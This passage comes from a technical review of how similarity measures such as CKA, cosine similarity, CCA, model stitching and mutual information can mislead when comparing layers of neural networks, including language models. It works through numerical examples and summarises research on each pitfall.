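Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani also compared image networks with the same architecture but different training. Some had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. The researchers calculated the directions in which the two groups' sensitivities differed most and distorted images slightly along them. On new images and new networks, these distortions affected the two groups differently, and the difference was much larger than for distortions in random directions. The experiment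 shows that Jacobians can reveal which changes a network will react to. Measures based on activations also separated several of the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that activations conceal the difference.

In mouse visual cortex, a version of the measure that allows for neural noise correctly matched recordings from the same brain area in different animals 45.8% of the time, compared with 28.8% for CKA and 16.7% for guessing. CKA was slightly better at matching recordings from the same depth within one area, at 48.3% to 46.6%. The paper doesn't test language models, so it leaves open how much sensitivity and activation similarity differ between neighbouring transformer layers.

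### Neighbouring layers that respond in the same directions

In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared the Jacobians of different layers in 38 trained language models. They left out the skip connection, which itself produces similarity between the Jacobians, so they compared only the layers' updates.

A Jacobian can be broken down into pairs of directions, one for the input and one for the output. A change along an input direction comes out along its partner, multiplied by a factor called the singular value. Written as matrices, $J=USV^\top$, with the input directions in $V$, the output directions in $U$ and the factors in $S$. To compare layers $\ell$ and $m$, Aubry and colleagues describe one layer's Jacobian using the other's directions:

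$$A=U_m^\top J_\ell V_m.$$

If both layers use the same pairs of directions, all the large entries of $A$ lie on its diagonal. The share of $A$ off the diagonal therefore measures how badly the two layers match. Layers that match well are called "coupled".

In trained models, but not in untrained copies, the directions with the largest factors were coupled across many layers. Coupling grew steadily during the training of two Pythia models (6.9 and 12 billion weights) and became strongest between adjacent layers. This is direct evidence against applying the random-network theory to trained models, because the theory requires each layer's weights to be independent of the others'.

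Models with stronger coupling also did better on benchmarks. Among models without fine-tuning, coupling accounted for 75% of the variance in average scores, more than the number of weights, depth or width. The models came from six organisations that used different data and methods, so good training may well produce both coupling and high scores without one causing the other. Aubry and colleagues also trained 64 small vision transformers. Randomly skipping layers during training increased coupling, and among networks with the same rate of skipping, those with stronger coupling were more accurate.

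Coupling between layers can determine whether a change in the input grows, even when each layer's response is weak. Suppose each of 32 layers amplifies changes along one direction by 10% and leaves all other directions alone. If every layer amplifies the same direction, a change along it grows by a factor of $1.1^{32}$, or about 21. If every layer amplifies a different, perpendicular direction, no change grows by more than 10%. The layers are equally sensitive in both networks, so examining them one at a time would not reveal the difference.

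Coupled layers don't always compound a change in this way. Suppose each of the 32 layers takes any change along direction $a$ and adds 10% of it along a perpendicular direction $b$. The layers are perfectly coupled, but none of them responds to what the others have added. A change along $a$ therefore produces an effect along $b$ that grows by the same amount at every layer and reaches 3.2 times the original change after the last one. A change compounds only if the output directions of one layer match the input directions of the next, and the coupling score doesn't test this.

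Aubry and colleagues assume such a match when they use coupling to explain why token vectors grow exponentially with depth in most of the trained models. They treat each layer's update as the Jacobian multiplied by the state itself. This is doubtful for pre-norm transformers because normalisation makes the update nearly insensitive to the state's length, so the Jacobian multiplied by the state is close to zero. The compounding argument applies to small changes in the stream but doesn't explain why the stream itself grows.

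They also measure how straight a path the state takes through the network. They scale each layer's update to length 1, add the updates, and divide the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1, and a path of $L$ perpendicular updates scores $\sqrt{L}$, which is 5.7 for 32 layers. The average was 6.5 in untrained models and 4.3 in trained ones. Training therefore makes the updates point in more similar directions, though the paths remain far from straight.

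## Ways the measurements themselves mislead

A similarity score can misrepresent how similar two layers' activations are. Unrelated layers can score 0.8 or more when the researcher uses too few inputs, or when one unit or token has very large values. Other faults push the score of closely related layers towards zero. Researchers can correct most of these faults with little extra compute.

### Too few inputs

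Suppose two layers have nothing to do with each other, and every activation is an independent random number from a normal distribution. Their CKA should be 0. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score that the ordinary formula returns instead. For $n$ inputs and two layers of $d$ units each, it simplifies to

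$$\frac{d}{n+d+1}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, unrelated layers score 0.80. With 10,000 inputs they score 0.29, and with 100,000 they score 0.04.

The bias in CKA comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products it compares. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and each layer has $d$ units with variance 1. Each input's dot product with itself is then about $d$ at both layers, while the dot product of two different inputs is about $\sqrt d$ in size and can have either sign. The $n$ diagonal entries therefore agree between any two layers, but the other entries agree only if the layers are related. The squares of the diagonal entries add up to about $nd^2$ and those of the other entries to about $n^2d$, so the diagonal accounts for about $d/(n+d)$ of the total.

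The bias also raises the scores of related layers, such as neighbouring ones. If $b$ is the score the ordinary formula gives unrelated layers and $c$ is the true CKA, the formula gives roughly $b+(1-b)c$. With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 units, a true value of 0.5 becomes 0.90 and a true value of 0.9 becomes 0.98, so pairs of layers with very different true CKA look almost equally redundant.

Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, which reduces the bias. The bias depends on the effective dimension, or participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the variances along all directions, divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 100, unrelated layers score only 0.09. But effective dimension can change with depth, which changes the bias. With the same 1,000 inputs, a pair of layers with a true CKA of 0.5 would score 0.55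 if their effective dimension were 100 and 0.75 if it were 1,000. A plot of CKA against depth can therefore rise or fall even if the true similarity is constant.

The debiased estimator removes the source of the problem. It sets the diagonal of each table to zero and then centres the remaining entries with slightly different divisors from the usual ones:

$$\tilde a_{ij}=a_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{l}a_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k}a_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}a_{kl}\qquad(i\neq j).$$

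CKA is then the cosine between the two corrected tables. Unrelated layers score about 0 on average, so a single score can be slightly negative. Kornblith and colleagues added this correction in an updated version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues found that later studies still used the uncorrected formula.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 units. By their approximation, ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Debiased CKA stayed at zero. They also compared two image networks with brain recordings from people viewing 720 of the same images. Ordinary CKA hardly fell when they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the response to a different one. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for some brain areas when the pairing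 was correct.

Too few inputs also inflate CCA scores and the $R^2$ of the best linear map. For unrelated layers, the mean squared canonical correlation and the linear map's $R^2$ are both about $d/(n-1)$, or 0.41 with 10,000 inputs and 4,096 units. Testing the map on held-out inputs solves the problem. Per-unit Pearson correlation and cosine similarity have no such upward bias. With 1,000 inputs, the Pearson correlation of two unrelated units averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

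### Shuffling as a general control

Shuffling is a control that works for any similarity measure. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the order of the inputs in one layer's recordings 200 times and recalculate the score each time. They then rescale the observed score so that the value exceeded by only 5% of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. If that threshold is 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. In tests on random data, the calibrated scores stayed at zero regardless of the number of units and inputs, and for CKA they closely matched the debiased estimator.

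The shuffling has to account for how the researcher collected the inputs. Tokens from one text resemble each other, so anyone who keeps every token as a separate row should shuffle whole texts. The control tests only whether two layers are related at all, which nobody doubts for neighbouring layers in a residual stream. To find out whether they are more similar than accumulation would make them, a researcher also needs the orthogonal-update reference.

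Searching for the best match inflates scores further. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 scores will be above the typical score even if all of them are due to chance. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by also taking the maximum over all pairs in each shuffled version. A pruning method that selects the most similar run of layers has the same problem, so the score of the selected run will tend to be a little too high. Measuring that run again on new texts would correct this.

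Calibration can change a study's conclusion. Some researchers believe that vision and language models represent inputs more similarly as the models improve. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a measure based on nearest neighbours. For each input, this measure finds the ten most similar inputs in each model and counts how many appear on both lists, so its chance level is under 1% here and doesn't depend on the number of units.

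Shi, Han and colleagues dispute the interpretation in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). They show that the CKA trend can disappear because of the search over layers, since the chance level of the maximum rises with the effective dimension of the activations. Among LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared models at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, the trend kept its sign after calibration. They also found that the overlap in the nearest-neighbour measure falls as the number of inputs grows, because the ten nearest neighbours are then closer together and the measure tests finer detail. The number of neighbours should therefore grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

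Both studies compare separate models, but the same choices affect a curve of similarity against depth. Two calibrated curves are comparable only if they use the same inputs and the same rule for choosing layers.

### Outlying units

Consider two vectors with 4,096 units each. One unit has the value 300 in both, and the other 4,095 have unrelated values with variance 1. The cosine similarity is about

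$$\frac{300^2}{300^2+4095}=0.96.$$

When a single unit produces nearly all of the similarity between two layers, the rest of the vector could change completely without affecting the score much. Researchers call such units rogue or outlier dimensions. A massive activation has the same effect when it appears in the same unit at both layers.

The right control depends on whether the large value varies from input to input. If it is always close to 300, subtracting each unit's average removes it, and the cosine falls to about 0. Pearson correlation and CKA both include this subtraction.

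If the large unit varies, it distorts CKA more than the average cosine. Suppose one unit's activations are identical in both layers, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, while the other 4,095 units are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. CKA weights each direction by its squared variance, so its true value is $10{,}000/14{,}095$, or 0.71. The average cosine is only about 0.02, because the large unit makes up a small part of each vector's squared length. Subtracting averages doesn't help, because the large unit's average is already 0. A researcher can instead divide each unit by its standard deviation, leave out the large unit, or remove the direction along which the activations vary most.

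Each of these controls changes what the score measures. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a unit that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a lot, and it makes the result depend on the choice of axes in the residual stream. Leaving out a large unit can hide something the network uses, since a large value also affects how much normalisation shrinks the rest of the vector. Reporting the score with and without the control is safer. If the two differ greatly, the original score mainly reflected the outlier.

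Per-unit Pearson correlation makes this fault easy to spot if the researcher looks at the whole distribution. In the example, one unit has a correlation of 1 and the others are scattered around 0.

### Outlying tokens

A few samples with extreme activations can distort the correlation as much as a unit with extreme activations can. Suppose that a unit's activations at two layers are unrelated for 99% of the samples, but the remaining 1% lie 30 standard deviations above the others at both layers. If the other samples have variance 1 at each layer, the outliers add $0.01\times0.99\times30^2$, or 8.9, to both the variance and the covariance. The Pearson correlation is therefore $8.9/9.9$, or about 0.90. Spearman correlation, which replaces the activations with their ranks, is only about 0.03.

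In language models the usual culprit is the first token, whose vector Gahtan and colleagues found to be more than 200 times the usual length in Llama 3.1 8B. Its influence depends heavily on how the researcher combines the tokens:

- If the researcher calculates the cosine for each token and then averages, the first token of a 500-token text contributes 0.2% of the result.
- If the researcher averages the token vectors first, it can contribute almost everything. A vector 200 times the usual length adds 0.4 of a normal length to the average of 500 tokens. If the other 499 vectors are unrelated, they partly cancel out and leave an average only about 0.045 long. Two layers that share nothing except the first token's vector would then have a cosine of about 0.99.
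- If the researcher keeps every token as a row, the first tokens dominate CKA, and unrelated layers can score close to 1.

Centring, which subtracts the average across texts, removes the start marker's effect if every text has the same length and begins with the same marker, because the marker then adds the same amount to every text's average vector. If the lengths differ, the marker adds more to the averages of short texts than to those of long ones. Centring doesn't remove this difference, so CKA can be high simply because both layers' average vectors vary with text length.

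The simplest control for outliers is to leave out the first token. Scaling every token's vector to length 1 also reduces the effect of outliers at other positions. Removing the largest direction deals with both extreme units and extreme tokens, but it can also delete a real difference between texts. Gahtan and colleagues tried versions of all three in their study of effective depth.

### A few images that make a block

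Maps of CKA between the layers of large image networks often contain a bright square, where dozens of consecutive layers look almost identical. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced these squares to a small number of images in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*.

In each layer of such a block, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in activations. As its share approaches 100%, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two layers' main patterns across inputs, and the other directions stop affecting it. Nguyen and colleagues found that most test images fell close to zero along this direction, but a few were orders of magnitude further out, and these were largely the same images in every layer of the block.

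These dominant images shared simple features, such as blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another. Plain blue images activated the network from the first run even more strongly. When Nguyen and colleagues left the most dominant 10% of images out of the calculation, the block disappeared in all three runs, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

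The layers had looked interchangeable because they all reacted strongly to the same background colour. Their activations differed much more for ordinary images. Nguyen and colleagues also prevented these blocks of similar layers by discouraging a dominant direction in the activations during training, without reducing the network's accuracy on new images.

The experiments used image networks that were large relative to their training sets, so they don't show how common dominant inputs are in language models. But a researcher can easily repeat the check by sorting the inputs by the length of their activation vectors, leaving out the top 1% and then the top 10%, and seeing whether the blocks remain.

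### Similarity inherited from the inputs

CKA compares how two layers arrange the inputs, so it can be high because both layers have kept the arrangement the inputs already had. For example, two photographs of the sea resemble each other before any network processes them, and the first layers of almost any network will keep them close together and away from a photograph of a forest.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show this with 20 small images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They took two copies of an image network, added a large amount of different random noise to each copy's weights, and compared the copies' first layers. The two layers had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version trained further on similar images had a CKA of only 0.95, even though they should have far more in common.

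Their remedy is to subtract what the inputs explain. $K_0$ is the table of similarities between the raw inputs, and $K_\ell$ is the corresponding table for a layer. For each of the two layers, they find the multiple $\alpha K_0$ closest to $K_\ell$ and subtract it, then compare the remainders. This reversed the order of the two scores, giving 0.43 for the damaged networks and 0.72 for the related ones. With only 20 images, finite-sample bias probably also accounted for some of the original 0.99.

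In a larger test, Cui and colleagues measured how often related networks scored clearly higher than networks with scrambled weights. At the fourth of eight stages, the corrected CKA identified all 50 related pairs, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on the method of scrambling. From the fifth stage on, neither version identified more than a few, so the correction helps mainly in early layers.

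In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues compared the early layers of a network trained on normal labels with those of an untrained network and of one trained to memorise random labels. CKA was high in both comparisons, although the networks' filters looked completely different.

Neighbouring layers of one network really do share inherited similarity, so it misleads only when someone takes the score as evidence that the layers perform the same computation. In a transformer, each token's starting vector is the natural counterpart to the raw image. Suppose the table for each of two layers consists of a part inherited from the starting vectors and an unrelated part of its own that is one third as large. The similarity between the tables is $9/(9+1)$, or 0.9, and it falls to 0 after the correction.

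### Pushing CKA up and down on purpose

An extreme input raises CKA when both layers contain it. When only one of them does, the score collapses. Davari and colleagues derive what happens when a researcher copies a layer's activations and moves some of the points in the copy further and further away in one direction. If a share $\rho$ of the points stays where it was, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

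$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the average of the points that stayed, $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of all the points, and $D$ is the effective dimension.

After centring, moving one point away is equivalent to moving all the others in the opposite direction, so the formula covers a single outlier with $\rho=1/n$. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100, and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the centre, CKA falls to about 0.001 even though the other 9,999 points have not moved.

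Davari and colleagues confirmed this with a trained network's activations for 10,000 images. Moving the activations of one image pushed CKA close to 0, but only when they moved very far. CKA also dropped to about 0 when the researchers moved the activations of groups of images in a direction that didn't cross class boundaries, yet a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

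Researchers took a small image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to produce whatever CKA map they wanted. The new training objective rewarded the network for preserving its original outputs and for matching a target map.

| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
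| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |

Other targets were pictures, including a Christmas tree and a carrot, and accuracy stayed above 85% for these too. When Davari and colleagues examined the network with the "all similar" map, they found that it had moved part of one class far away from the other images. This is the same change that the formula describes, although they had not explicitly trained the network to make it.

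The experiment shows that a network's accuracy constrains its CKA map very little, so two networks with different maps may behave in almost the same way. It doesn't suggest that most published maps are wrong, because these networks were trained to distort their maps and ordinary networks aren't. Nguyen and colleagues' blue backgrounds are a natural example of the same mechanism.

*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes a variant of CKA to address doubts about its reliability. The variant accounts for the lower-dimensional curved surface on which complex data often lie.

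### Testing the measures against behaviour

A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and not to other changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) turned this idea into a benchmark in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. Besides CKA and PWCCA, they tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one layer's activations to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

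One study deleted the directions of least variation, one after another, from the last layer of BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. It counted the damage as detected once a measure showed a larger difference than it did between two BERT models with different random starting weights. PWCCA passed this threshold after about 55% of the directions had been deleted, Procrustes after about 85%, and CKA only after 97%. At that point, a simple classifier trained on the remaining activations correctly judged whether a sentence was positive or negative 63% of the time, down from 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

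PWCCA had the opposite weakness. The PWCCA distance between layer 7 of one BERT model and layer 7 of another was larger than the distance between layer 7 and any other layer within the first model, so random differences between training runs affected the distance more than even large differences in depth did.

For the main benchmark, Ding and colleagues used the network or layer that scored best on a given test as a reference. They then checked whether networks or layers with test scores further from the reference's also had activations that differed more from it. The table shows the rank correlations between these two differences for language models, where 1 is perfect agreement.

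| What varies | Behaviour measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and depth | Classifier on question-answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Starting weights and depth | Classifier on sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting weights and deleted directions | Classifier on sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning run | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
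| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

CKA did best when depth varied, which is the case closest to the layer diagnostic. Some of that success is easy to achieve, because activations and classifier accuracy both change steadily with depth. No measure was very useful for predicting how well models would handle antonyms or numbers. Procrustes was the most consistent measure and was never far behind the best one.

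The next table shows how the faults affect the main measures used to compare neighbouring layers, including cosine similarity and per-unit correlation, which the benchmark leaves out.

| Fault | Per-unit Pearson | Cosine | Linear CKA | CCA and best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | Noisy, no upward bias | Noisy, no upward bias | Too high | Too high |
| Large constant value in one unit | No effect | Too high | No effect | No effect |
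| Large variation in one unit | Affects that unit only | Small effect unless extreme | Outlier dominates | Little effect on plain CCA; can dominate the others |
| Extreme tokens or examples at both layers | Too high | Too high if tokens are averaged first | Too high | Linear map too high |
| Extreme example at one layer only | Too low | Little effect on the average | Near 0 | Linear map can be too low |
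| Structure inherited from the input | Raises score in residual networks | Raises score in residual networks | Raises score | Raises score |
| Change confined to weak directions | Depends on the units involved | Easily missed | Easily missed | Plain CCA detects it; linear map can miss it |

The weaknesses of cosine similarity and debiased CKA overlap only partly, so agreement between the two measures is better evidence than either alone.

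A theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) suggests that the choice of measure shouldn't matter much, but it offers little reassurance about the layer diagnostic. It concerns two networks that solve the same hard task with no units to spare. If the activations of one network are a linear function of the other's at two adjacent layers, the individual units must also match, apart from their order and scale, so a loose measure and a strict one would agree. The theorem compares separate networks rather than layers of one network, and it applies only to units that the task needs. Language models that still work after losing a quarter of their layers don't seem to meet that condition.

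### Stitching networks together

A researcher can use model stitching to test whether the later layers of one network can use another network's activations, instead of comparing two sets of activations. The researcher connects the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B with a small linear layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network performs well, B's layers can use A's activations after a simple linear transformation.

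In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues stitched together image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For a 20-layer residual network, most of the combined networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. Stitching after the first layer gave the worst results, which still reached 80% of the original accuracy.

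Researchers used a linear map to connect the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B. They fitted the map either to bring A's activations as close as possible to B's or to make the combined network give the right outputs. The second method worked much better, and the first failed badly at several layers. In a ten-layer network, training the map for correct outputs improved the outputs while CKA and the map's $R^2$ both fell. Activations can thus become more useful to the next layers while becoming less similar to the ones those layers normally receive.

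Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself with a connecting layer that at first changed nothing, so the CKA between the activations before and after it was 1. They then trained the layer to lower CKA while keeping the network's outputs the same. CKA fell below 0.7 with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas stitched pairs of different residual networks had an average CKA of 0.92. A network can therefore work almost as well with activations that are less similar to its own, as measured by CKA, than another network's are.

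Deleting a layer is a strict form of stitching, with no connecting layer to translate between the layers on either side. Adding a trained linear connection could help show whether accuracy drops because information is missing or only because it is in a format the later layers weren't trained on.

Stitching can also make networks seem more similar than they are. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) discusses an earlier finding that stitching works even between networks trained to rely on different visual cues. One network might recognise an object by its shape and another by a coloured mark in the corner of the image, but the connecting layer can learn to convert the first network's classification into a form the second can use.

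Their stricter test trains the connecting layer on artificial images. They make each one by adjusting random noise until it produces almost the same activations at the stitching point in the first network as a real image, though the two look different. The training target is the second network's own response to the artificial image. If the second network relies on something the first one ignores, it responds differently to the artificial image and the real one, and the connecting layer learns a poor translation.

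With this test, networks that used different cues no longer looked alike. Athanasiadis and colleagues also found that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images are less similar to ordinary ones than earlier stitching studies suggested. All of their experiments used one type of 18-layer image network.

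## Why correlation is not a measure of information or computation

Even a perfect measurement of the similarity between two consecutive layers doesn't show how much information the second layer has kept or whether it has done anything useful. A layer can change every activation without losing any information, and small changes to the activations can still matter a great deal.

### Mutual information

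Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a network's input $X$ and a layer's activations $T$, it is

$$I(X;T)=H(X)-H(X\mid T).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the input, and $H(X\mid T)$ is the number still needed by someone who knows the activations. With four equally likely inputs, the entropy is 2 bits. A layer that maps each input to a different activation vector has 2 bits of information about the input. A layer that maps two of the inputs to one vector and the other two to a second vector has 1 bit. Many papers use natural logarithms and report information in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

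Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, based a theory of deep learning on two properties of mutual information. One is that reversible changes don't affect it. Rotating all the activations by 90 degrees gives a cosine similarity of 0 but loses no information. The other is the data-processing inequality. If a network computes layer 2 from layer 1 alone, then

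$$I(X;T_1)\ge I(X;T_2),$$

so a layer can lose information about the input but never add any.

In a transformer, the inequality applies to the vectors of all the tokens together. The last token's vector alone can gain information about the prompt from layer to layer, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

### Why the true curve is flat or infinite

A plot of $I(X;T)$ against depth is useless as a picture of information flow in an ordinary trained network. Such a network is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. If the input can vary continuously, its exact value has infinitely many digits, the activations generally preserve infinitely many of them, and the mutual information is infinite. If the set of inputs is finite and each input has its own activation vector, the mutual information equals $H(X)$ at every layer.

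Goldfeld, van den Berg et al. (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if the nonlinear function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, this second case holds for almost all weights, even when later layers have fewer units. ReLU is an exception because it turns all negative totals into zero, which can merge different inputs.

To get a curve that varies, researchers either sort the activations into bins or pretend that the network adds noise to them. The result depends on the size of the bins or the amount of noise. Suppose a unit's activations on four equally likely inputs are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35. The unit has 2 bits of information about the input with bins 0.1 wide, 1 bit with bins 0.2 wide, and none with bins 0.4 wide.

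### The dispute over compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small tanh networks to sort 4,096 input patterns into two classes. They divided each unit's range into 30 bins to estimate how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct label during training. Information about the label rose in a short first phase, and then information about the input fell in a much longer second phase. They called this fall compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. They believed compression was largely why deep networks don't overfit, or do well on training examples but badly on new ones.

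Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed all of this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They explained the difference using a single unit as an example. As its weight grows, tanh pushes nearly every activation towards −1 or 1, so almost all inputs end up in two bins and the binned information falls to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads the positive activations over more bins.

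Compression also appeared when Saxe and colleagues trained tanh networks on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness from the updates. It did not reliably accompany good performance on new data, since some tanh networks compressed but still overfitted and some linear networks did well without compressing. One part of the theory held in a modified form. In a task where 70 of 100 inputs were irrelevant, the network's information about those 70 fell after an initial rise, although its total information about the input did not fall.

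Saxe and colleagues also note that networks with identical outputs can have different amounts of information once a researcher assumes noise. Suppose one network multiplies its input by 1 twice, and another multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. Both return the input unchanged. If the input and the noise added to the middle layer are normally distributed with variance 1, that layer has 0.35 nats of information about the input in the first network and 2.31 nats in the second.

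Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to every hidden unit during both training and use, which makes the mutual information finite and meaningful. A little noise did not reduce the accuracy of a network for recognising handwritten digits, which made about 50 errors on its validation images both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05.

In a noisy version of the original tanh network, information about the input did fall during training, when the activations for inputs of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned curves for networks without noise follow the same clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore observed a real change in the activations, but not a loss of information. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98%, compared with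 97% without the constraint.

Neither remedy works well for large layers. In the digit network, even two bins per unit gave almost the maximum possible information at every layer throughout training, because nearly every image had its own combination of bins. With two bins per unit, a layer of 4,096 units has $2^{4096}$ possible combinations. The number of samples the noise method needs grows exponentially with the number of units. Even for the small tanh network, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples, though 4 million were enough in practice.

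The two sides didn't reach agreement. In *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv (2021; spelled Schwartz-Ziv in the 2017 paper) still describes training as fitting followed by compression, but accepts that exact calculations are possible for only a limited set of problems.

### Language models keep the whole prompt

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for transformer language models that read from left to right. With probability 1, the map from prompts to the last token's final state is injective, meaning that any two different prompts give different states.

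In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. Because the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set where random weights land with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different final states. They then show that gradient descent can't move the weights onto the set from the second case in a finite number of steps.

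The model computes its final state from the token vectors at any earlier layer, so those vectors together must also identify the prompt. The true information about the prompt is therefore the same at every layer, and a similarity curve cannot show where a language model discards information about its input, only that the information changes form.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that matched. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the states of all the tokens at one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method works one position at a time, trying candidate tokens until the model reproduces the state recorded at that position.

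The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a 2026 paper that extends the result to output probabilities, mentions the same limitation. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between two states. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two prompts' states was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the last. A difference of 0.001 is enough in principle to identify a prompt, but it may not affect what the model does next.

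### Falling information in Llama 3.1 8B

In the experiment that produced their per-unit correlations, Fernando and Guitchounts also estimated the mutual information between each unit's activations at one recording and at the next. The mutual information dropped sharply in the early layers, most steeply across MLP steps, even though the correlations rose.

If both activations are normally distributed, these trends contradict each other. For two jointly normal variables with correlation $r$, knowing one leaves a share $1-r^2$ of the other's variance unexplained, and the mutual information is

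$$I=-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2).$$

If two variables are jointly normal with correlation ρ, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). This is 0.51 nats at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.16 nats at 0.95, so information rises with the strength of the correlation. If only one variable is normal, the formula gives a lower bound on their mutual information.

The activations may not be normal. In the earlier example where 1% of samples had extreme values at both layers, the correlation was 0.90, for which the formula gives 0.83 nats. The true information is only 0.06 nats, because one layer's activation reveals nothing about the other's except whether the sample is an outlier. Correlation can therefore rise while information falls if a few samples develop extreme activations with depth. The massive activations of the first token can't cause this in Fernando and Guitchounts's data, since they recorded only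 the last token. But the activations in their first recording are certainly not normal. They come before any attention step, so all samples that end in the same token have identical activations.

The estimator is a more likely cause. Fernando and Guitchounts estimated smooth probability densities from their 1,000 samples and give the formula

$$\sum p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

A density is a probability per unit of activation, so a sum over a grid of points should multiply each term by the area of a grid cell. The printed formula omits this factor. If Fernando and Guitchounts's code also omits it, and the grid stretches to fit the data, then doubling all the activations divides the result by four without changing the true information. Suppose the correlation rises from 0.8 to 0.95 while the activations double in scale. The true information more than doubles, but the sum falls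 by 43%. Fernando and Guitchounts note that their estimate of the information fell as the activations grew. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before estimating the information would test this explanation.

They interpret the result as a real change in how the model represents text, suggesting that it spreads information over more dimensions and that later layers favour linear relationships over nonlinear ones. This is possible if the early layers have strong nonlinear relationships that correlation misses. But they also found that the later layers' activations vary along fewer directions, which is hard to reconcile with spreading over more dimensions. Information arriving from other units should also weaken the correlation between a unit's old and new activations, yet the correlation rose. Until someone repeats the measurement on rescaled activations, the drop is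 weak evidence of any change in the model's processing.

### Layers that undo each other's work

Comparing consecutive states can also fail to show that one layer reverses the previous layer's update. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and layer A adds an orthogonal update of length 2. Layer B then either removes that update or adds another of length 2, orthogonal to both. In either case, the cosine between each layer's input and output is 0.98. The cosine between layer A's input and layer B's output distinguishes the two cases, because it is 1 if layer B cancels layer A's update and 0.96 if it doesn't.

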